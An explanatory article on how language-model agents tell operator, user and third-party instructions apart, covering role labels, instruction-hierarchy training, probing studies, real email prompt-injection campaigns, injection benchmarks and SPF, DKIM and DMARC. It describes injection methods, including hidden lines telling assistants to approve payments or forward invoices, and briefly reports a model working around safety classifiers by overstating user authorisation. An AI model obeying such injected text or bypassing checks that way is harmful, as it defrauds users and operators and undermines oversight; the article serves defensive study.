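# How language model agents can tell whose instructions they are reading

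## Why does an agent need to know who wrote an instruction?

A language model agent is a program in which software turns some of the text a large language model produces into actions, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or making a payment. The operator is the company or person who deploys the agent and sets standing rules for what it may do. The user is the person the agent works for, often an employee or customer of the operator. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts operators, users and itself as the model's "principals". Much of what an agent reads comes from none of these principals. Incoming mail, web pages and shared documents are third-party content, meaning text that neither the operator nor the user wrote as an instruction.

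The people whose words an agent reads have different rights over what it does, and an agent that cannot tell their words apart cannot respect those rights. An office worker can usually tell where an order came from because they recognize the voice or see who handed it over, but a model has only the text that its software gives it.

### How many sources become one sequence

A model's context window is the text it reads before producing its next output. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how an agent typically fills it. The context window starts with a system message that sets out the agent's role and the tools it can use, followed by the user's task. The model then writes some reasoning and names a tool, along with any inputs the tool needs, such as a search term for a mailbox. The software runs the tool and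 adds the result to the context window. The model rereads the whole context window and chooses its next step, and this repeats until the task is complete.

A chat template, which is formatting code specific to each model, joins the messages together and marks whether each one comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. These markers are called role labels. Hofer and colleagues point out that once the template has run, only the labels separate the operator's rules from the body of an email. The model has no separate input for each source and processes all of the text through the same mechanism. But developers do train models to give the labels weight, and they publish rankings to go with them. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling multiple instructions.

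An email's From line is part of the email, so it reaches the model as text inside the tool's output, like the rest of the message. The company's mail server may have checked the sender when the message arrived, but the model receives the result of that check only if the software passes it on. The role label shows only that the mail tool returned the text, not who wrote it.

### The invoice example

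Suppose a finance employee opens a chat with a mail assistant and asks it to pay this week's invoices. By the time the assistant is ready to pay, its context window contains four relevant texts.

The operator's rules, which come first, let the assistant pay suppliers on an approved list and require a second member of the finance team to confirm any new bank details. The employee's request comes next. The mailbox search then returns a supplier's email with an amount, a due date and bank details, followed by a sentence telling AI assistants to treat the payment as already approved. The search also returns an email in the employee's name that asks the assistant to pay one more invoice today, into an account the company has never used.

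That last email is an old type of fraud, now aimed at an assistant instead of a person. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails whose sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and asked their accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. To make the request believable, the sender added a fake invoice and a forwarded exchange between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow, which the sender also impersonated. The people who received those emails could at least ask in person, but the assistant in the example has only the email's text and whatever checks its operator has built.

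### Authentication, integrity and authorisation

To decide what to do with each of the four texts, an agent must answer three separate questions: who the text comes from (authentication), whether it has changed since its author sent it (integrity), and what that source is allowed to have the agent do (authorisation).

| Text | Who sent it? | Has anyone altered it? | May this source have this done? |
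|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's rules | The operator, through its own software | Only someone with access to that software could | Yes. The rules set limits for everyone else |
| Employee's request | The employee, if the login is sound | Only someone with access to that software could | Yes, within the operator's rules |
| Supplier's email | Probably the supplier; the mail system can check the domain | Possibly, and the bank details are the obvious target | The supplier may send a bill but may not approve its payment |
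| Email in the employee's name | Unknown | Unknown | The employee may order payments, but new bank details need a second person |

An instruction can come from the real sender and still lack authority. A criminal may have written the sentence addressed to AI assistants, but an impatient supplier could also have written it to get paid sooner. In that case, the email would be authentic and unaltered, and would pass even a perfect check on the sender. The assistant should still ignore the sentence, because suppliers do not approve their own invoices.

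The assistant has not authenticated the email in the employee's name. If the employee did write it, most of the request falls within the employee's authority. The assistant cannot infer authorship from the name, and email's domain checks (the standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC) concern the organisation behind an address more than the person who wrote the message. Even if the assistant were certain that the employee wrote the email, the operator's rule about new bank details would still apply, so the assistant would have to hold the payment.

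Integrity matters most when a message passes through several people. Suppose the supplier sends a correct invoice, a colleague forwards it, and someone along the way replaces the account number. The supplier exists, the debt is real and the employee did ask for payment, but the money goes to the wrong account because the supplier didn't write the account number in the final message.

None of this establishes that a message is true. An intruder who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send false bank details from the supplier's real address, and the email will reach the company exactly as the intruder wrote it. The company can help protect itself by comparing those details with a separate record, such as the account number it already has on file. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a test in which a trusted reference helped in a similar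 way. ThreatLabz, the research team of the security firm Zscaler, ran its own agent on 26 models and sent it to a site that impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when the testers supplied the genuine site for comparison.

### Text that an agent must use and must not obey

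The assistant needs strangers' text to do its job, so it can't be protected by keeping that text away from it. The amount, the due date and the account number are all in the supplier's email. The assistant has to act on those details without taking instructions from the email's author.

When an employee asks an assistant to "pay this week's invoices," the employee expects it to find the missing details in the mail. The supplier's email can provide those details, such as an amount of $4,000, but the authority to pay comes entirely from the employee, within the operator's rules. A statement in the email that the payment is approved isn't one of the details the employee asked for, and the supplier has no authority to approve the payment.

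Grammar is a poor guide to whether a line is information or an attempt to give orders. Ordinary invoices are full of imperatives, such as "pay within thirty days" and "use the account below", so a filter that removed every command from incoming mail would also remove the payment terms. Harmful text can also take the form of plain data. A false account number diverts money as effectively as a command would if the assistant accepts it without checking. The distinction depends on who wrote the line and what the user asked for, and the assistant can't determine either from the words alone.

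### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when text in third-party content gets an agent to follow the text's author instead of the operator or user. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022, after people had shown on social media that a line typed into an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3 could override the developer's instructions. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. They can't separate instructions from other text this way when a language model takes in everything as one sequence.

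In those early cases, the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, the first study of injection through content that an application retrieves. In this attack, someone outside the conversation places instructions in material that the model will fetch while working for somebody else. Greshake and colleagues showed that it worked on real products, including the chat version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and call the earlier kind direct. The sentence in the supplier's email in the invoice example is an attempt at indirect injection.

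Security companies do not always use the terms this way. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* reserves "direct" for injections that try to make an email agent do something, and "indirect" for those that try to persuade an AI-based mail filter that a malicious message is harmless. Jailbreaking is a separate problem, in which the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. An agent under prompt injection may do only things its developer generally allows, such as forwarding an email, and the harm comes from doing them on an attacker's instructions.

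Injection success rates vary widely between models. Hofer and colleagues tested automated attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chats, where software checks whether the agent actually sent the email or moved the money. Their stronger method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and in about 5% against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Injections tuned on small models did not carry over to GPT-5. Several generations of models have followed GPT-5, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, GPT-5's rate was low but not zero, and an assistant that reads hundreds of strangers' emails a week gives an attacker many attempts.

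### Injected instructions in real mail

In the first half of 2026, most of the prompt injections that security firms found in real email were aimed at filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injection Sublime Security was seeing tried to trick AI security tools into giving harmless verdicts. Microsoft (2026) searched email for hidden prompt injection and instead found finance-themed phishing that used the same concealment methods to get past filters.

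*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an analysis, published by the email security firm Barracuda on 7 October, of a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment with the password beside it, while hidden text could lead an assistant to summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant summarising it to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee might well trust the assistant's summary even if they would have distrusted the email.

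A case two weeks later was even closer to the invoice example. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company. Their display names, the free-text names that a mail program shows beside an address, were those of the target's own founders or chief executive. The emails offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, to rush the recipient, and included a fake chain of replies as background. They also contained hidden instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice to an address that looked like part of the target company's accounts payable process. The senders were therefore lying about who they were and giving the agent an order that no outsider had the authority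 to give.

None of these accounts reports an assistant that obeyed. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was. Sublime Security tried the October message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report the email. Part of this variation may arise before the model reads the email. Arntz (2026) notes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that each product extracts and prepares mail differently, which may remove the hidden text.

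The evidence that agents can obey planted instructions comes from tests by academics, such as the AgentDojo experiments that Hofer and colleagues ran at ETH Zurich, and by security firms that sell protection against such attacks. In a laboratory trial by one such firm, Forcepoint, hidden text in an email led an unguarded summariser to report an invoice at more than five times its real amount. In an experiment by another firm, Zscaler, an agent visited a live scam page that posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Mascellino reports that the agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models.

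## Do role labels and training tell a model who is speaking?

Role labels can protect an agent only if outsiders cannot forge them and the model acts on them. Careful software prevents most forgery. It is less clear whether models act on the labels themselves or on cues that usually accompany them, such as the style of users' requests.

### How software writes the labels

Role labels began as a formatting trick. Early language models had learned only to continue text, so a model given a question might reply with another question. People got answers by writing the prompt as a script, with a speaker's name before each line, which made an answer the most likely continuation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers later replaced those typed names with markers that software inserts, and then came to rely on the markers for security as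 well.

The markers are hard to forge because they are encoded differently from ordinary text. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Developers reserve a few of these numbers, the special tokens, for role labels and similar markers. When the software encodes an email, it should use only the ordinary vocabulary. If the sender has typed an exact copy of a label, the copy then becomes ordinary tokens for letters and punctuation. The chat template puts the real special tokens around the encoded text.

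Companies that offer a model over the internet can enforce this on their own servers, where their software writes the labels for every customer. An operator who runs an open-weight model has to enforce it themselves. The protection fails if the operator's software joins the labels and the email into one string, then encodes the whole string with special tokens enabled. This is an ordinary programming error with a standard fix, like the errors that allow SQL injection.

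Even an unforgeable role label shows only which channel text came through. The user label, for example, covers everything that comes through the user's chat session, including an email the user pastes in and anything somebody else types at the user's keyboard.

### How training ranks the sources

A model treats a special token as authoritative only if it has been trained to. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the usual method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the operator's system message above the user's messages, and both above tool output, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions at different ranks either agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if conflicting ones had never appeared. They treated any instruction in tool output as a conflict.

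After this training, the model's resistance to attempts to extract its system message rose by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had kept jailbreaks out of the training examples. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists later methods that pursue the same goal with different training signals. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers to an input that contains an injection, and rewards it for preferring the answer that ignores the injection. In SecOPD, published in August 2026, a second model reads the clean input, and its predictions guide the model that reads the injected version. All of these methods reward a model for ignoring an injection, whatever led it to do so.

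### What the developers' written rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules more detailed than a ranking. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, quoted text, file attachments and tool output have no authority by default, and the model should treat instructions inside them as information. The rule about quoted text covers the pasted email, which appears under the user label even though the user has not adopted its words. Users and operators can give such text authority only in their own unquoted words, for example by asking the agent to follow the steps in an attached file.

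Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what to do based on its principals' guidance. If unverified text in the user's turn is presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more trust than it would give a user. Claude can be less wary if the instruction is to be more cautious, since anyone may give that instruction. If another agent passes on an approval that it had no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which it may need to confirm.

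Under either set of rules, the assistant in the invoice example would treat the supplier's sentence about approval as information and nothing more.

Models do not always follow such rules. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. But the same model resisted prompt injections better than any earlier Claude model on an external benchmark. Ignoring a stranger's hidden command and doubting an unproven claim of permission seem to be partly separate skills, and an agent that handles payments needs both.

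### What probes find inside a model

A model may ignore an injection because it has identified the text as tool output. Ye and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the models.

At each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes information about the text so far. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these hidden states. A probe trained to predict roles from ordinary conversations could score well by detecting only the style, because label and style always go together in those conversations. For example, text under the user label also sounds like a person asking for something.

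Ye and colleagues ruled that out by using the same words under every label. For each model, they took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each passage in five labels in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. The probe could therefore learn only how the labels affected the hidden states. For a token with hidden state *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call P(user | *h*) the token's "Userness" and P(tool | *h*) its "Toolness".

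Ye and colleagues first tested the probes on a correctly labelled conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The tokens of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, compared with 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the reply's. The probes' training data contained no conversations, so this result suggests that they had learned something general. When the researchers deleted all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%, although a probe that had learned only the effect of labels should have had nothing to detect. Finally, they put the whole conversation under the user label, and the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

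An agent faces a different mismatch when text that sounds like a user's message arrives under a tool label. To measure this, Ye and colleagues ran user messages from 200 conversations through four models, once under the correct label and once under a tool label.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under a tool label | Toolness under a tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
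| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under a tool label stayed between 76% and 88%, when it would have been close to zero if the label determined it. The study used four open-weight models from 2025, because outsiders can probe only models whose internals they can read.

The model recognises the operator's rules by a different cue, their position in the context window. On gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the window scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly labelled system message that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues also tested 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. They used the ratio of system to user scores, measured before the model wrote anything, to predict whether it would follow the user's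 instruction. These predictions scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on text length.

### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether these scores are related to what an agent does. They ran gpt-oss-20b as an agent with access to a workspace containing a file of simulated passwords, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page was a copy of a Wikipedia article into which they had inserted a command to send the file to an outside server. They kept the command's wording the same but used 212 versions of the text around it, some of which included a claim that the command came from the user.

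They made 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the average Userness of the command's tokens. In the group with the lowest Userness, the agent sent the file 2% of the time. The rate rose almost steadily from group to group, reaching 70% in the group with the highest.

Variants that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Ye and colleagues used a regression to test whether such claims persuade a model directly and raise Userness only as a side effect. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role each variant claimed. They estimated that an increase of ten percentage points in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds that the agent would obey.

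They also designed an attack that should work only on a model that misjudges where text comes from. They compared it with an ordinary injection in the same web-page task, on six OpenAI models from 2025: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-5. The ordinary injection succeeded against gpt-oss-20b in 26% of attempts and against the other five in at most 2%. The new attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. In a related chat test, rewriting the attack text in a plainer style while keeping its argument cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

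The experiments are good evidence that these models infer roles from style and that this inference affects their behavior. They are weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Userness was 3 to 12 points lower under the tool label in all four models in the table, so the label still has some effect inside them. A linear probe could also miss a clearer representation of the label elsewhere in the model. The rise from 2% to 70% comes from one fairly small model, one command and ten articles. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and only the developers could run the same test on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

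### Registering the source or recognising the attack

Five of those six models resisted the ordinary injection almost completely, which is surprising if models confuse roles so easily. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the models had learned what common attacks look like.

The supplier's email contains a sentence telling AI assistants to treat the payment as approved. An assistant might ignore it because it recognizes that the sentence arrived in a tool's output, where nothing counts as an order, or because the sentence resembles injections from its training. On a test made of familiar attacks, the assistant would get the same score either way.

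An assistant that registers the source of an order can resist a new kind of attack without knowing anything about it, because it does not follow orders in tool output, whatever they ask for and however they are phrased. An assistant that relies on resemblance to known attacks has no basis for recognizing a new kind until its developer has seen it and trained against it. This is why Ye and colleagues expect only the perception of sources to carry over to new attacks.

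Relying on resemblance also causes problems when there is no attack. An assistant that has learned to distrust requests to change bank details will also distrust them from the finance employee, who may be entitled to make them. Ye and colleagues argue that control then passes from the people who hold authority to the model's judgement of which actions look acceptable.

Tests of published defences support their view. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues defeated most of 12 defences by adapting their attacks to each one. But the two kinds of resistance are not so sharply separated in practice, because learning from some attacks can help against others. Wallace and colleagues' model became better at resisting jailbreaks that its training had left out.

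### Marking the source of every token

A role label marks the edges of a message, and the model has to apply it to all the tokens in between, which may number in the thousands. Some researchers have changed the model itself so that each token is marked with its source.

Before a model processes a token, it turns the token's number into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, adds a second vector that depends only on the source. For token *w* from source *r*, the model starts from

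*x* = *e*(*w*) + *s*(*r*)

where *e*(*w*) represents the token and *s*(*r*) is a vector that the model learns for each source. A stranger who writes an email can choose every *w* in it, but the software sets *r*. A role label works differently, since it is one more token in the sequence and its influence has to compete with everything around it.

The mark could still fade as the text passes through the model's layers. Sanjay Kariyappa and Edward Suh (2025) therefore add a separate source vector at every layer, a method they call Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR). They tested it against attackers who could read the model's internals and use them to optimise an injection. AIR reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier methods of enforcing the hierarchy.

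This addresses the fault that Ye and colleagues describe more directly, because the mark is present at the tokens whose style misleads the model. But the model still has to learn from examples what to do with the mark. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to test whether such a change alters how a model represents roles or only teaches it more attack patterns. The software also has to assign the source correctly. If it treats a pasted email as the user's text, every word in it will carry the user's mark.

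### How well current models resist injection

Injection success rates have fallen steeply since 2025, which is the best evidence that training works. Anthropic's figures are the easiest to follow over time because the company reports results for repeated attempts. In late 2025, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

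Results for the next model, Opus 4.6, depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Two months later, *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reported a 0.43% success rate for a single attack on a graphical interface. In browser tests, attackers breached 1 of 148 environments, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.6.

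Claude models did so well on the older Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic replaced it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic built the new one with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and attackers can use 1,130 injections that work across many situations. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 5.5% with 15 attempts against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a separate test with 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

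Some of these figures describe a whole product, not just a model. Anthropic ran its injection tests of Fable 5.1 in the setup customers get, where a safeguard classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in those tests ran on Opus 4.8. If so, Fable 5.1 itself resisted every attack it handled, and attacks succeeded only when the classifier passed them to the older model, which is easier to inject.

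Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, a model from October 2026. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which come from third-party content. It therefore failed nearly 300 times as often on the kind of content that makes up most of what a mail assistant reads. OpenAI and Anthropic tested with different attacks, so their figures can't be used to rank their models. VentureBeat compared the main developers' safety documents in spring 2026. It found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on its connectors, the links to outside services, but had published only one score, without showing how it changed with repeated attempts. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

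Attackers can usually try more than once, which raises their chance of success. Hofer and colleagues tested an attack on GPT-5 that could query the model and refine its injections in response. Its success rate was about 5%, but it reached its goal in about 30% of cases when it could make four independent attempts. Attackers can also try many targets at once. If an injection worked on 0.2% of agents, an email containing it sent to a thousand agents would succeed against about two.

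Outside tests still find successful attacks. In *FrontierBreach*, a late-2026 test, PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, gave agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It then attacked them with injections generated from attack chains it had found in the real world, aiming for serious results such as stolen data or ransomware.

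The large fall in attack success rates makes current agents safer, whatever the cause. But a model could have a low rate against a fixed set of attacks either because it registers the source of an instruction or because it has learned to recognise attacks. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the model on attacks that don't resemble familiar ones.

### Injections that stay close to the task

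Gong and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, called NTBench, and tested seven models on it in autumn 2026. In most injection tests, the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's request, such as an advertisement in the middle of a summary. They suspected that models had learned to reject instructions that obviously abandon the task, so they wrote injections that would lead to almost the right answer. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. A conventional injection is an instruction to change the account password, while the new ones are instructions to set up the same payment a day later, or for 51 instead of 50.

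The attacker in NTBench can add one instruction at a set place in a document, message or tool result. It cannot change the rest of the text or the operator's and user's instructions, and it has no access to the model's internals. It gets three attempts, which the researchers fixed in advance and used on every model. But the program that wrote the injections had the user's request and a correct answer. A real outsider would have to guess the request, although someone who sends an invoice, for example, can guess it quite well.

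The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded, across ten sets of language tasks such as answering questions, summarising and completing code.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Near-miss, incorrect | Near-miss, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
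| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

For every model, a single injection that asked for an incorrect near-miss succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal. This was true even of Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained specifically to resist injection. It resisted the conventional attacks, but near-misses succeeded more than ten times as often. The gap was largest in code completion, where GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every conventional attack but produced the attacker's incorrect line in 56.6% of cases.

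Agents showed the same pattern. In AgentDojo's simulated offices and bank accounts, injections with unrelated goals succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, depending on the model. Injections that asked for a slightly wrong action succeeded in 7.5% of cases with Opus 5 and 32.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is a little rough because Gong and colleagues counted an injection of the second kind as successful once the agent made the wrong tool call, while injections with unrelated goals had to change the simulated environment to count.

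Other choices in the test may have raised the rates. The researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, set it low for most of the others, and added no defences around the agents. A language model decided whether each attack on a language task had succeeded. When three experts checked a sample of its decisions, it agreed with their majority 91% to 93% of the time. Experts also confirmed that 91% of the sampled incorrect targets for language tasks were errors. None of this could explain a gap as wide as 0.4% to 33%.

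The results fit Ye and colleagues' account better than the low figures from the developers' own tests do. A model that ignored orders in tool output would have refused near-misses as firmly as it refused advertisements. Some of the failures may have another cause, though. In one example from Gong and colleagues, a user wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes that give the starting time as 10 a.m., and the attacker adds a line asking for 11 a.m. An assistant that writes 11 a.m. may have obeyed the line or read it as a correction to the notes, and either counts as a success for the attacker. Perfect attention to role labels would stop the assistant from obeying the line but not from reading it as a correction, because the notes and the line share a tool label that doesn't show that two different people wrote them.

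## How do SPF, DKIM and DMARC check where an email came from?

The tool label on an email shows only that the mail tool returned it. The company's mail server has more evidence of where the email came from, because it dealt directly with the machine that delivered the message and can look up what the supposed sender's organisation has published about its mail. The standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC set out how a server can use this information. All three check domains, such as the part of an address after the @ sign, rather than individual people.

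### The two sender addresses

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, or SMTP. The sending machine connects to the recipient's server and gives its own name, an address for the sender and the address of the recipient. It then sends the message itself, which begins with header lines such as From, To and Subject.

An email carries two sender addresses. The first is the envelope sender, which the sending machine gives during the connection and servers use to return mail they can't deliver. The second is in the From line, which mail programs show to the reader. The two often differ for ordinary reasons. For example, a company that sends its newsletter through a bulk-mail service may keep its own address in the From line and have undeliverable mail returned to the service.

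SMTP does not require either address to be true. Any machine that sends mail can use any domain it wants in each of them (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*). A stranger can pose as the supplier in the invoice example just by typing the supplier's address.

Receiving servers can check these addresses against records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains. Normally only a domain's owner can publish records under it, so any server can treat those records as statements from the owner.

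### SPF checks the sending machine

With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may use the domain as an envelope sender. A bulk-mail service that owns the domain bulkmail.example might publish this record:

```
bulkmail.example.  IN TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/24 -all"
```

The record permits the 256 internet addresses that begin with 192.0.2. The "-all" at the end rules out every other address.

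When a machine connects and gives an envelope sender at bulkmail.example, the receiving server fetches this record and looks for the machine's internet address in it. SPF passes if the address is on the list and fails if the record rules it out. An owner who isn't sure the list is complete can end it with a weaker statement, which gives an inconclusive result for unlisted addresses. If a domain has no record, the result is "none". Kitterman recommends running the check during the SMTP connection, when the server can be sure of the machine's address and the owner is less likely to have changed the record since the message was sent.

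SPF doesn't check the From line or the text of the message, so it can't detect changes to the text. Legitimate mail can also fail SPF. If a university automatically forwards a graduate's mail to a private mailbox, the final server receives it from the university's machine, but the envelope sender is usually still the original one, whose domain has never listed that machine.

### DKIM checks a signature

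DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature to the message. The signing domain's mail server makes the signature with a private key. The domain's owner publishes the matching public key in DNS, where anyone can use it to check signatures but not to make them.

To sign a message, the server first computes a hash of the body, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone changed the text. It then uses the private key to sign that hash together with selected header lines. It puts the signature in a new header line called DKIM-Signature, which also lists the signing domain (marked "d="), the name of the key (the "selector") and the header lines the signature covers.

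The receiving server reads the domain and selector from this line and fetches the public key from DNS. It recomputes the hash from the body it received, then uses the key to check the signature. DKIM passes if the hash matches and the signature is valid. If either check fails, under the standard the server should treat the message as unsigned.

Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) write in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* that a valid signature means the domain takes some responsibility for the message and the hashed content has not changed since the server signed it. The signature may not cover the whole message. For example, Kucherawy (2019) notes in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* that a signer may leave out the Subject line. Someone could then change the subject in transit without breaking the signature.

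The signature must cover the From line, but the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain on that line. Crocker and colleagues separated the signer from the supposed author so that a mailing list or a bulk-mail service can take responsibility for mail that somebody else wrote. A bulk-mail service can therefore put a valid signature on a message whose From line shows the supplier's domain.

A DKIM signature usually survives automatic forwarding, because the forwarding server doesn't change the content, but it usually fails after a mailing list adds a footer to the body. It also protects a message only between the signing server and the receiving one. In the earlier example, where someone replaces the account number in a forwarded invoice, a colleague who forwards the invoice by hand sends a new message. The colleague's mail server may sign that message, but the signature would be valid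 whether or not the account number was correct.

### DMARC compares the domains

SPF and DKIM don't prevent a forged From line, because anyone who owns a domain can pass both. A criminal can register a domain, list a server for it and sign every message, then put someone else's domain in the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, therefore counts a pass only if the domain that passed matches the one in the From line. It calls this match identifier alignment.

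A receiving server applies DMARC in six steps:

1. It extracts the domain from the From line. If it finds no domain there, or more than one, it normally stops.
2. It looks in DNS for a DMARC record for that domain, at the domain's name with "_dmarc." in front. If there is none, it looks for a record at the parent domains. If it finds no record at all, DMARC does not apply to the message.
3. It collects every domain that passed SPF or DKIM.
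4. It tests whether each of those domains aligns with the From domain.
5. It records a pass if at least one aligns, and a fail if none does.
6. If the message fails, it decides what to do under its own local policy, which can take account of the request in the domain owner's record.

The rule for a pass is:

**DMARC passes if (SPF passes and the envelope domain aligns with the From domain) or (DKIM passes and the signing domain aligns with the From domain).**

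DMARC requires only one aligned pass, from either SPF or DKIM, so a forwarded message can fail SPF and still pass DMARC through its DKIM signature. If a message has several DKIM signatures, any one of them can provide that pass.

The domain owner can require the two domains to be identical (strict alignment) or only to belong to the same organisation (relaxed alignment, the default). Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

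| Domain that passed SPF or DKIM | Domain in the From line | Relaxed alignment | Strict alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier.example | supplier.example | Yes | Yes |
| mail.supplier.example | supplier.example | Yes | No |
| bulkmail.example | supplier.example | No | No |

A server can't tell which domains belong together from their names alone. Two unrelated British companies may both have domains that end in "co.uk", and one large company may run dozens of departments under a single domain. The previous version of DMARC suggested consulting a public list of endings such as "co.uk", but it did not require any particular list, so two servers could reach different answers.

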